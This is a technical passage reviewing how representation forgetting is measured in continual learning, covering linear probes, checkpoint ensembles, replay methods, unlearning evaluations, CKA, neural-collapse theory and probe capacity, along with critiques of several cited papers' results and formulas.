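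Hess and colleagues also found that the score on an unseen task rises under plain fine-tuning and that a small replay store hardly changes it, but they object to the inference drawn from these results. A rising score shows that the network gains more useful features than it loses, even if it loses many. Replay's failure to help with new tasks would show that forgetting is harmless only if replay had stopped the network from losing features. In Hess and colleagues' exclusion test, replay did not clearly preserve any information specific to the old task. Much of replay's advantage in Davari and colleagues' tests came from keeping the old head matched to the representation, which does not help a new task with a new head.

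The 2022 paper's experiments also support the view that losing features hurts. Zhang and colleagues built artificial regression tasks whose correct low-level features they knew. Odd-numbered tasks used one set of features and even-numbered tasks used another. Units in the network's first layer moved towards the correct features of a set while a task used them, then drifted away during the next task. Their similarity to the correct features stalled at around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

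The researchers then added gating adapters, switches that turn off units a task doesn't need and shield them from its updates. Similarity rose to nearly 1, and the network learned unseen tasks better. On TinyImageNet, the adapters also produced the best unseen-task score of all the methods compared. So the claim that the issues are separate holds fairly well for forgetting at the output, but these results suggest it doesn't hold for the loss of features.

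### Saving a copy after every task

To measure how much the lost features would have helped, Hess and colleagues needed a network that learns in the same way but forgets nothing. Training on all tasks at once is a poor substitute because it also lets the network contrast each class with many more others. They instead saved a copy of the continually trained network after every task. They then passed each image through all the copies, joined the resulting representations into one long vector and fitted a linear probe to these vectors. The copies contain only what the network had learned at some point in the sequence.

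On the held-out task, the saved copies did much better than the final network alone. Excluding what both had learned from task 1, Hess and colleagues report an improvement of 27.4% for the copies and 9.3% for plain fine-tuning.

The figures of 27.4 and 9.3 can't be percentage points, because they are 18.1 apart and the total gains over an untrained network in the paper's table of results (0.365 and 0.249) are only 11.6 points apart. They fit the table if they are percentages of the accuracy after task 1 and that accuracy was about 0.64. On that reading, plain fine-tuning gained about 6 points from the other eighteen tasks, and the saved copies gained nearly 18. "Almost three times" is therefore a fair description only of learning after task 1. Measured from the untrained network, the copies gained about one and a half times as much as plain fine-tuning, because both networks learned a lot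 from task 1.

A longer vector also makes classes easier to separate. Hess and colleagues controlled for this by compressing the joined representation back to its original length with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Accuracy fell slightly but stayed well above that of plain fine-tuning. It fell much more with Barlow Twins, perhaps because that method spreads information over many directions.

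Compression doesn't remove another possible advantage of combining several networks, which often improves accuracy even when none of them has forgotten anything, because their errors partly cancel out. Hess and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the absence of forgetting. A control that combined an equal number of networks trained on the same task would show how much of the difference comes from having more networks. The checkpoint result is good evidence that forgotten features would have helped with new tasks, but the size of the benefit is probably an upper estimate.

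### Training methods that kept task-specific information

Hess and colleagues ran the same tests on four methods for reducing forgetting: replay, LwF, Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) and PackNet. MAS resembles EWC and penalises changes to the weights that most affect the network's output. PackNet reserves some weights for each task and freezes them after training on that task.

| Method | Average probe accuracy right after a task | Gain on the unseen task | Information specific to task 6 at the end |
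|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.860 | 0.249 | Little or none |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 0.815 | 0.247 | Little or none |
| MAS | 0.792 | 0.259 | Little or none |
| LwF | 0.852 | 0.321 | Some |
| PackNet | 0.792 | 0.195 | Kept by design |
| Saved copies | 0.864 | 0.365 | Kept by design |

LwF was the only method that kept task-specific information in a representation shared by all tasks. It also closed about three fifths of the gap between plain fine-tuning and the saved copies on the unseen task. Davari and colleagues concluded from probe scores that LwF preserves hardly more than fine-tuning does. The results of the exclusion test contradict that conclusion, at least on MiniImageNet.

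Replay and MAS had lower relative forgetting than plain fine-tuning but did not accumulate more knowledge. Hess and colleagues suggest that these networks learned less from each task, as the lower scores in the first column indicate. A method can therefore show less relative forgetting without producing a better representation.

Larger replay stores increased the gain on the unseen task, to 0.298 with 50 images per class and 0.309 with 100, a fifth of the training data. But the final lead over the exclusion model on task 6 stayed small. Storing more images let the network learn more from old and new data together, but it still lost anything it couldn't learn from that mixture.

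PackNet forgot nothing but had the smallest gain on the unseen task. Each task uses its own selection of weights, so the representations for different tasks have little in common. This supports the part of the 2022 argument that good retention doesn't guarantee a representation that is useful for anything else.

### Memorised images on CIFAR-100

Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, repeated the probe measurement with a ResNet-18 on a CIFAR-100 sequence. They fitted probes for task 5 to checkpoints throughout the sequence and averaged the results over five runs. Probe accuracy rose when the network trained on task 5, then quickly dropped to its earlier level. This reproduces the pattern behind high relative forgetting. They didn't train an exclusion model, so the study doesn't independently confirm the part of the argument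 that relies on one.

They added a test with memorised images, which ought to be the hardest to recover from other tasks. Their memorisation score compares networks trained with and without a particular image:

mem(x) = P(correct on x, trained with x) − P(correct on x, trained without x).

For example, if networks classify an odd-looking photograph of a chair correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 30% of the time when trained without it, the photograph's score is 0.65. The score makes the same comparison as the exclusion model, but for a single image. Leaving out one image at a time would require far too many networks, so Kozal and colleagues estimated the scores from 250 networks, each trained on a random half of the data.

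The probe's accuracy on highly memorised images followed the same course as its accuracy on ordinary test images, even for the images with the highest memorisation scores. The two should have differed if the representation retained individual images. Probes on checkpoints from other tasks also classified a substantial share of the memorised images correctly.

There are two problems with treating this as evidence about memory. First, the scores come from ordinary training on all classes at once, and Kozal and colleagues warn that a network trained task by task may memorise different images. Second, the memorised images are training images, and the probes were trained on data from the same task, so a probe may classify such an image correctly because the probe learned it, whether or not the backbone retained it.

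### Unlearning and the retrained network

Machine unlearning researchers need the same comparison, but they want a trained network to lose the influence of certain data rather than keep it. A high probe score after unlearning is therefore a failure. The natural standard for judging the score is a network retrained from scratch without that data.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested seven methods for making a ResNet-18 unlearn airplanes, one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They froze each backbone, trained a linear layer on all ten classes with the original labels, and measured the share of airplane images it classified correctly. The last column divides each network's lead over the retrained network by the original network's lead of 53.1 points.

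| Network | Output accuracy on the forgotten class | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class | Share of the original's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.20% | 100% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 45.14% | 0% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.02% | 2% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.55% | 49.38% | 8% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.18% | 17% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.24% | 47% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.24% | 47% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.68% | 56% |
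| POUR-P | 0% | 83.38% | 72% |

The retrained network never trained on CIFAR-10 airplanes, yet its probe score was 45%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. SCRUB's score of 46% is therefore about what one would expect from a network that never learned the class, though comparing it only with chance would suggest a serious leak. Four other methods, SSD, Amnesiac and the two versions of POUR, look just as successful when judged by their outputs, but a probe can recover 25 to 38 points of extra accuracy from their representations.

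UNSIR's score is harder to interpret. Its probe recognised only 24% of the images from the nine classes UNSIR was supposed to preserve, so the method had damaged the whole representation. Given how often the probe is wrong on those classes, it may be right about airplanes partly because it labels too many images as airplanes.

The 45% reference is uncertain. Yong and colleagues started the CIFAR-10 networks from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which probably made the retrained network's features more useful. They also trained the probes for only ten passes with a small step size, so longer training might raise several of the scores. And they don't say whether the airplane images used for scoring were separate from those used to fit the probe. These problems can't easily explain the differences of 25 points or more, but SCRUB's difference of less than one point is too small to support a conclusion.

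An unlearned network can match the retrained networks' probe score and still differ from them in other ways. On images of the forgotten class, SCRUB's representation had an average CKA of 0.52 with the retrained networks, while the retrained networks averaged 0.80 with each other. Yong and colleagues then trained the unlearned networks on five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes until test accuracy on that class reached 90%. SCRUB reached 90% in 4 or 5 passes, although it lost all accuracy on the other classes. Seven of ten retrained networks took 44 to 48 passes, and the other three never reached 90%. Amnesiac, which had a much higher probe score, didn't reach it in any of three runs. The probe score therefore didn't predict how easily a network would relearn the class.

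In the unlearning studies, the same kind of comparison with an untaught network found a great deal of leftover information. This answers a possible objection to the exclusion model, that such a comparison always comes out near zero because features from other classes are so useful. Hess and colleagues' result may differ because their network changed more. It went through 50 passes over each of at least ten further tasks before the final test, while the unlearning methods make brief or targeted changes to a finished network.

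## What theory says a probe score fixes and how separability decays

A refitted probe's score can stay the same even if a network completely reorganises its features or discards most of the detail within each class. Simple algebra shows why, and also why a low similarity score between two checkpoints doesn't prove that anything was lost. Two theories of forgetting published in 2025 predict how fast old classes become harder to separate. Their predictions about depth, width and replay mostly match experiments, but neither theory directly bounds how much accuracy a probe loses.

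### Changes that leave the best probe equally good

Suppose that a layer's representation of an image is z at the end of task 1, and that further training turns it into

z′ = Az + b,

where A is a square matrix with an inverse and b is a vector, both the same for every image. Suppose also that a probe on the old features computes the class scores Wz + c. On the new features, a probe with weights WA⁻¹ and bias c − WA⁻¹b computes

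WA⁻¹(Az + b) + c − WA⁻¹b = Wz + c.

The scores are the same for every image, so the predictions are too. Because A has an inverse, the same argument works in reverse, so neither checkpoint allows a better linear classifier than the other. In the network whose two units changed places, A swaps the coordinates and the probe's weights go from (1, −1) to (−1, 1).

This holds for any label, not just the classes of task 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) points out that the same algebra applies inside a network. If we multiply one layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by that matrix's inverse, the next layer's output doesn't change.

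### Weight penalties and early stopping

The algebra shows that an equally good probe exists, but the fitting procedure may not find it. Many procedures penalise the sum of the squared weights. If further training shrinks the feature that separates cats from dogs to a tenth of its size, the probe needs a weight ten times larger, which raises the penalty on that weight a hundredfold. A penalised probe will usually end up with a smaller weight than it needs and may rely more on other, less useful features. Rotations and reflections don't cause this problem because they don't change the sum of the squared weights.

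Stopping the fit early has a similar effect. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the size of its feature, so if a feature shrinks tenfold, each step is a tenth as long while the weight has ten times as far to go, and progress is about a hundred times slower. As Kornblith and colleagues note, gradient descent fits the directions with the most variance first, and the solution depends on the scale of the features if training stops early. Scale also matters when there are too many features for the data to determine a single boundary. Many boundaries then fit the training images perfectly, and the scale of the features affects which one the probe learns.

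In practice, researchers train probes for a fixed number of passes, so a small drop in probe accuracy may partly reflect a change in the scale of the features. One remedy is to whiten the features before fitting the probe, so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. After whitening, z and Az + b differ only by a rotation or reflection. But whitening also magnifies directions that contain only noise, which can itself lower the score.

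### Perfect class accuracy with less information

An invertible linear change to a representation guarantees an equally good probe, but the converse is false. For example, if a layer represents four kinds of animal with two units and further training sets the second unit to zero, the change can't be inverted, yet a probe that needs only the first unit can score just as well as before.

| Animal | Before | After |
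|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Siamese cat | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Poodle | (−2, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Husky | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |

A probe for cats against dogs needs only the first unit and scores 100% at both checkpoints. A frozen probe that reads only this unit would also still score 100%. But a probe for tabbies against Siamese cats drops from 100% to 50%. The two kinds of cat now have the same representation, so no later processing of this layer can distinguish them.

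When ordinary training continues after a classifier has fitted its training images, the representations of each class tend to shrink towards a single point. The training objective does not reward preserving differences within a class. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, observed this shrinkage in every task of their continual training runs.

### What CKA measures

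Some studies use centred kernel alignment (CKA) to judge whether a representation survived. To compute linear CKA, researchers pass the same images through two checkpoints and arrange the representations in matrices X and Y, with one row per image. They subtract the mean of each column and calculate

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues explain the formula in terms of pairs of images. XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of images at one checkpoint, and YYᵀ contains the same for the other. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables of numbers, so it compares which images each checkpoint treats as similar.

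Davari and colleagues and Ramasesh and colleagues both print the CKA formula with the norms in the denominator squared. In that version, doubling every activation in X would cut the score to a quarter, and a representation compared with itself would generally not score 1. Both papers describe CKA as unaffected by scale, and their published values, such as 0.97 for a block that hardly changed, fit the correct formula, so the error is probably a misprint that didn't affect the calculations.

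Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by one number doesn't change CKA, but other invertible changes do. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property because they proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change can't tell two representations apart once each has as many independent directions as there are images.

The drawback is that CKA can fall when a probe loses nothing. Suppose X has d uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and further training stretches one of them by a factor s. Then

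CKA = (s² + d − 1) / (√d · √(s⁴ + d − 1)).

For a representation with 25 directions, this gives:

| Stretch of one direction | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| Without limit | 0.20 |

The lower limit of CKA in this example is 1/√d. At every step, an unpenalised probe can divide one of its weights by s and make exactly the same predictions as before. In the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment, the last block's CKA of 0.22 is about as low as this limit, so it isn't surprising that a refitted probe on that block lost less than six points.

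CKA can fall even further when the directions start with unequal variance. If one of two directions is ten times as wide as the other, and further training swaps their widths, CKA falls to 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can compute the same function and match exactly under the paper's definition of alignment while their CKA tends to zero.

A high CKA doesn't prove retention either. Suppose cats and dogs differ only along one narrow direction, and an unrelated direction is ten times as wide. Erasing the narrow direction reduces the probe to guessing but leaves CKA above 0.9999. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites work by Murphy and colleagues showing that CKA is biased towards its maximum with few images and many dimensions. For reasons like these, *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses CKA only to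 describe overall geometry and warns against treating it as a direct proxy for linear separability.

CKA is still linked to probes. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA measures the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two representations over many possible tasks. The link is easiest to see for a probe with a very heavy weight penalty. If X is one checkpoint's representation, the probe's weights for a target y are proportional to Xᵀy, and its predictions to XXᵀy. If Y is a second checkpoint's representation, the overlap between the two checkpoints' predictions, averaged over random targets, is proportional to the trace of XXᵀYYᵀ, which is the numerator of CKA. CKA therefore resembles a heavily penalised probe averaged over all possible labels, while research on forgetting usually concerns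 one set of labels and a probe with little or no penalty.

### Alignment error as a substitute for probe accuracy

Probe accuracy is hard to analyse mathematically because it depends on a classifier that someone has to fit. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, replace it with a quantity they call representation discrepancy:

D = min over T of max over x ‖h_t(x) − T h_{t+n}(x)‖.

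Here h_t(x) is a layer's output for image x after task t, and h_{t+n}(x) is its output for the same image after n more tasks. T is a matrix that maps the later representations back onto the earlier ones. D is the largest error that the best such matrix leaves on any training image of task t.

If D is zero, any classifier C on the old features has an exact equivalent CT on the new ones. If D is small, the class scores can change only slightly, and only images close to the old boundary can change class. A small D therefore means little accuracy was lost, at least on the images used to calculate D.

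The discrepancy D can be large even when little was lost. In the example with four kinds of animal, D is 1 although the probe for cats against dogs still scores 100%. Multiplying all activations at both checkpoints by ten would multiply D by ten without changing the best probe's score.

Kim and colleagues prove that

D ≤ μcR · (ω² + ω) / (ω² + 1).

R is the length of the longest representation of a task-t image in the layer, measured right after task t. ω is the distance that representations in the layer below have moved since then, divided by the length of the longest representation in that lower layer. The constants μ and c, both at least 1, describe how much the layer's weights and its ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, shorten the vectors that pass through them.

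The proof divides the error into two parts. One part comes from the movement of the layer's inputs, and T can reduce it by shrinking everything. The other comes from the mismatch between the old weights and the mapped new weights, which grows if T shrinks things too much. Kim and colleagues choose a compromise in which the mapped weights equal the old ones divided by 1 + ω². That step, and the conclusions they draw from the bound, require three assumptions:

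- A matrix exists that turns each layer's later weights into its earlier ones. This is always true if the weight matrices are square and invertible. Kim and colleagues also fitted such matrices in a plain ReLU network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, and the mismatch fell close to zero.
- The distance between old and new representations grows in proportion to the number of further tasks. Earlier work by Guha and Lakshman had proved that it grows no faster than this, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no one had shown it grows this fast. It can't do so forever if activations stay within a fixed range.
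- The relative change in the weights during each task gets smaller as the network gets wider. This assumption also comes from Guha and Lakshman, who supported it with experiments.

Under these assumptions, the bound rises to a peak as the network learns more tasks, then settles at μcR. Kim and colleagues call the two stages the forgetting phase and the saturation phase. They report the peak as (1 + √2/4) times the final value, or about 1.35 times, but their formula gives (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21 times.

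We learn little about forgetting from the saturation phase. Setting T to zero shows that D can never exceed R, however the network changes. Since μ and c are at least 1, the bound is no tighter than this trivial limit once ω reaches 1, when the layer below has moved by as much as its longest representation. The curve levels off because of the bound's formula, so it doesn't show that the loss of probe accuracy must level off too.

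A second theorem limits how quickly the bound can reach its peak. The limit is higher for layers closer to the output and lower for wider networks. This suggests that forgetting is faster near the output and slower in wide networks, but the limit doesn't determine the actual speed.

### Experiments on depth and width

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by training a nine-block ResNet on two sequences of 50 tasks. One sequence used CIFAR-100, two classes at a time, and the other used shrunken ImageNet images, five classes at a time. They then fitted linear probes for the first task to every block.

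On both datasets, the loss of probe accuracy in the last block grew for about ten tasks and then stayed within a band. Blocks closer to the output reached that band sooner. Networks with 16 or 32 channels reached it later than the network with 8, which fits Davari and colleagues' finding that wider networks lose less probe accuracy. The timings are rough because Kim and colleagues took them from the first peak of a smooth curve fitted to noisy data.

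The discrepancy D accounted for 88% of the variance in lost probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 74% on ImageNet. Blocks with longer representations also lost more accuracy, as the bound suggests. But length increased almost linearly with depth, so nine blocks of one network can't show whether length or depth matters. Length alone is an unlikely cause, since rescaling a layer doesn't change the best accuracy a probe can reach.

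In a further test, the network after task 1 was much closer by this measure to the final network than to one with random weights. Kim and colleagues conclude that the final network retained substantial information about task 1. But the exclusion model shows that a random network is too weak a baseline, because training on the other 49 tasks alone might also have produced features much closer to the task-1 network's than a random network's are.

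### How old classes fade

Lanzillotta and colleagues call the fall in output accuracy "shallow forgetting" and the fall in refitted-probe accuracy "deep forgetting", which is the same as representation forgetting. Their theory starts from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears when a classifier trains until its training loss is close to zero:

- The representations of each class shrink towards the mean of that class.
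- The class means move to equal distances from their common centre and spread as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1).
- The head's weights line up with the class means.

The pattern holds only for images the network is training on. After collapse, the head uses only a few directions of the representation. With ten current classes, the centred class means span a nine-dimensional space, which Lanzillotta and colleagues call the active subspace.

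They propose that images from old tasks then behave like images the network has never trained on. On CIFAR-100 without replay, the means of the old classes lost almost all of their component in the active subspace soon after the network switched tasks. The remaining component was as small as that of classes the network had not yet trained on. This agrees with the result of Hess and colleagues' exclusion test.

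What distinguishes the old classes now lies mostly outside the active subspace. The current head doesn't read those directions, so changing the features there doesn't change the loss. According to the theory, only weight decay still affects them. Weight decay is a standard part of training that multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. The mean of an old class therefore shrinks as

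μ(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) · μ(t₀),

where t₀ is the step at which the collapse sets in and μ(t₀) is the part of the mean outside the active subspace.

The half-life is about 0.693/(ηλ) steps. With common settings, a learning rate η of 0.01 and a weight decay λ of 0.0005, that is about 139,000 steps. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained their CIFAR-100 ResNet with 0.1 and 0.0001, which gives about 69,000 steps. Each of their tasks took roughly 15,600 steps, so an old class mean would shrink by about 14% per task and keep about a quarter of its length after nine later tasks.

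This is too slow to explain most forgetting. In experiments by Hess and colleagues and by Kozal and colleagues, much of the probe accuracy gained on a task disappeared within the next task or two. Lanzillotta and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the late stage of training on each task, while forgetting probably begins in the early stage.

The derivation also has gaps. The network uses the same weights to compute all its features, so an update that improves those inside the active subspace can also change those outside it, even if the loss does not depend on them, and especially for old images that no longer affect the loss. The proof ignores this side effect, which could be much larger than the effect of weight decay. It also treats the features as proportional to the weights. In a plain ReLU network without biases, shrinking the weights in every layer shrinks the features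 once per layer, so they would decay faster than the proof predicts. The normalisation layers in a standard ResNet undo much of this shrinkage. The half-lives are therefore only rough guides.

### Why shrinking isn't the same as merging

To measure how well a linear classifier could separate two classes, Lanzillotta and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂).

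The numerator is the squared distance between the two class means, and the denominator is the total variance of both classes in all directions. For two old classes without replay, they show that the ratio changes in proportion to

1 / (β/v^(2(t − t₀)) + 1),

where v = 1 − ηλ and β is the squared length of the current class means. Old images continue to vary within the active subspace, by an amount that depends on β. As the distance between the old means shrinks, this variation makes up more and more of the total, and the ratio falls towards zero.

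But the SNR is only a lower bound on how separable the classes are, because it counts variation in every direction as noise, even in directions that a probe can ignore. For two bell-shaped classes with the same spread, the Mahalanobis distance is a better measure. It compares the gap between the means in each direction with the spread in that direction. The following example has one direction inside the active subspace, where the old classes don't differ, and one outside it, where they do. Everything outside the subspace then shrinks to a hundredth of its size.

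| | Gap between means | Variance outside | Variance inside | SNR | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| After | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 2 | 0.0008 | 8 |

The SNR falls by a factor of 5,000, but the two classes are exactly as separable as before. The shrinkage is an invertible linear change, so an unpenalised probe can undo it by multiplying one weight by 100. But Lanzillotta and colleagues' probe penalises large weights, so shrinkage alone could lower its score somewhat.

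One of their own tests also casts doubt on the role of β. According to the formula, old classes should become harder to separate as β grows. In networks that add new outputs, β grew with each task, apparently because the new classes' weights started out much smaller than the existing ones. When the researchers gave the new weights the same average size as the old, β stopped growing, but forgetting and accuracy barely changed.

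### Replay protects features before it protects the head

With replay, old classes keep a component in the active subspace. Lanzillotta and colleagues model the representations of an old class as a mixture. A share π behaves like fully trained data, and the rest behaves like data the network has never seen. As training continues, the SNR settles at a level proportional to

r² = π² / (1 − π)².

The paper concludes that any replay store, however small, guarantees that old classes remain separable. This follows from assuming that π is above zero whenever the network replays anything, but the guaranteed level of separability can be very low. If π is 0.05, r² is less than 0.003. The theory also doesn't predict π for a given number of stored images, and the paper contradicts itself on whether the effect of replay grows faster or slower than the store in single-head networks.

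The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained networks on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet or the CUB birds, and varied how many old images they stored for replay, from none to all. Small stores removed much of the loss in probe accuracy, but far larger ones were needed to do the same for output accuracy. The gap between the two accuracies closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. The gap was much smaller in networks with a separate head for each task. Networks pretrained on ImageNet lost almost no probe accuracy, even with very small stores.

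The paper gives exact figures for a harder variant, in which the researchers split CIFAR-100 into four tasks and limited the representation to ten units. They replayed 5% of the old data.

| Setting | Loss of output accuracy (points) | Loss of probe accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

The probe's score fell less than the output's in all three settings, but it still fell by 15 to 35 points. With so few units, old and new classes have to share directions, which probably makes forgetting worse.

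Neural collapse is a plausible explanation for the gap. As the network trains repeatedly on the same few stored images, their representations shrink tightly around their class means. Many boundaries separate these clusters perfectly, so the stored images don't determine which one the head should use. The representations of other images from the same classes are more spread out, and many fall on the wrong side of the head's boundary. Fitting a probe to all the old images provides enough information to place the boundary correctly.

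Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this explanation on TinyImageNet using linear discriminant analysis, which builds a classifier from class means and a shared covariance matrix. Ignoring the true covariance sharply reduced accuracy. Replacing the true means with those of the stored images reduced it further. When both the means and the covariance came from the stored images, the classifier did worse than the network's own head. The stored images therefore gave poor estimates of both the means and the covariance of the old classes.

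Lanzillotta and colleagues' results show that storing a small number of old images makes old classes easier to separate, but the features that separate them may be new. Replay keeps training the network on old images, so the network can relearn features as well as retain them. In Hess and colleagues' exclusion test, storing 20 images per class left little or no information specific to the old task. Lanzillotta and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results don't show that replay preserves what the network originally learned.

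### Whether a loss of probe accuracy is permanent

Lanzillotta and colleagues define deep forgetting as an "irreversible loss" of separability in the features. A linear probe can't show that a loss is irreversible, because the classes may still be distinct even if no single flat boundary separates them.

Suppose that after task 1 all cats have the representation (1, 1) and all dogs have (−1, −1). Further training then moves half the cats to (−1, −1), half the dogs to (1, −1) and the other half of the dogs to (−1, 1). The best linear classifier now gets only three quarters of the animals right. But the product of the two units is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, so a simple nonlinear classifier still scores 100%. The representation still contains all the information it had about the classes, and a later layer could make that information linearly readable again.

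The information may also survive in earlier layers, as it did in the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment. A real drop at the last layer can therefore still be easy to repair with old data.

Linear separability can even return without old data. It slowly recovered in Davari and colleagues' SupCon network, though new features may have caused the recovery.

The loss at a layer is permanent only if images from different classes end up with the same representation, as in the merged two-unit network. Weight decay alone shrinks the differences between old classes but doesn't remove them in any finite number of steps. In practice, rounding would erase the differences once they became small enough, but with a half-life of 69,000 steps or more, that would take millions of steps.

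## Probe capacity, sample size and baselines

A linear probe on 512 features has 513 parameters per class, including the bias. It can fit many sets of labels unrelated to what the network learned, so part of its score may come from the probe's own capacity. Another part may come from features that an untrained network would provide just as well. The same fitting procedure can also work better on one checkpoint's features than on another's, which makes checkpoints harder to compare.

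### How many labellings a probe can fit

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways of dividing p points into two groups that a flat boundary can separate. His formula assumes a boundary through the origin of an N-dimensional space and points in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. A bias counts as one more dimension, in which every point has the value 1. Of the 2^p possible labellings, the number of separable ones is

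C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the first p points extends to at least one separable labelling of p + 1 points. It extends to two if some separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(p, N−1) labellings have this property, and

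C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1).

For the four corners of a square, N is 3 (two coordinates plus a bias), so the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. The other two put opposite corners in the same class. The cats and dogs at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) were labelled this way, so no linear probe could fully separate them.

For 512 features and a bias, N is 513.

| Training images | Share of two-class labellings that are separable |
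|---|---|
| Up to 513 | 100% |
| 900 | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| 1,026 | 50% |
| 1,100 | 1.3% |
| 1,200 | Less than one in a million |

A ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its head, and CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. A probe that separates two CIFAR-100 classes therefore has 1,000 training images, few enough that it could fit most random labellings perfectly, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence about the network. With more images, a probe can rarely fit random labels perfectly, but it still scores above chance on its training images.

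Real features are rarely in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend Cover's count to data that lie on low-dimensional sets. They divide such a set into components and show that the halfway point comes at twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans, regardless of the total number of features.

This could make a large difference for trained image networks. Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023), in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, found that only about 10 of 512 directions mattered for classifying 10 CIFAR-100 classes, and about 80 for all 100. If the features did not vary in the other directions, a probe on 10 classes would reach the halfway point at around 20 images. They do vary a little there, and an unpenalised probe can use that variation if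 it trains for long enough, so its practical capacity lies between the capacities for 10 and 512 directions. It can also change from one checkpoint to the next as the features spread out or contract.

### Small probe sets and learning curves

Researchers avoid the problem with training accuracy by scoring probes on held-out images, which works as long as those images aren't near copies of the probe's training images. But the held-out score is noisy when the probe is trained on few images. If there are fewer training images than probe weights, infinitely many boundaries fit the images perfectly, and the boundary the probe learns depends on which images were sampled.

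The limited size of the test set also adds sampling error to a probe's measured accuracy. If the probe's true accuracy is a and there are m test images, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/m). A ten-class CIFAR-100 task has 1,000 test images, so the 64.8% that Davari and colleagues measured at the end of their sequence has a standard error of about 1.5 points from this source alone.

A better use of small samples is to fit the probe repeatedly on growing shares of the data. Gu and colleagues did this to test a penalty they call backward feature projection. While the network trains on a new task, the penalty measures how far

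A z

is from z′, where z is an image's current representation, z′ is its representation at the end of the previous task, and A is a matrix that trains along with the network. The features may rotate or stretch, provided that a linear map can still recover the old ones, which keeps the old classes linearly separable.

On CIFAR-10, adding this penalty to plain fine-tuning raised probe accuracy to about the level of DER++, a strong replay method that stored 200 images. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the penalty also beat a stricter one that held each feature to its old value. Its lead there was clearest when the probes were trained on a large share of the training data, so a comparison with only a small probe set would have understated it. Gu and colleagues probed the networks only at the end of training, so their curves compare methods but don't measure forgetting.

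In a forgetting study, plotting probe accuracy against the number of training examples at two checkpoints would show more than a single accuracy at each. A probe might reach 80% at both checkpoints but need 50 images per class at the first and 500 at the second. The label would then still be linearly readable at the second checkpoint, but the probe would need ten times as much old data to read it equally well.

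### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily probes fit arbitrary labels. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using context-dependent word vectors from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence of both the training and test data. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags.

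They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the control task. Using fewer hidden units, fewer training sentences or a suitable weight penalty made the nonlinear probes more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to constrain such probes, mostly didn't help.

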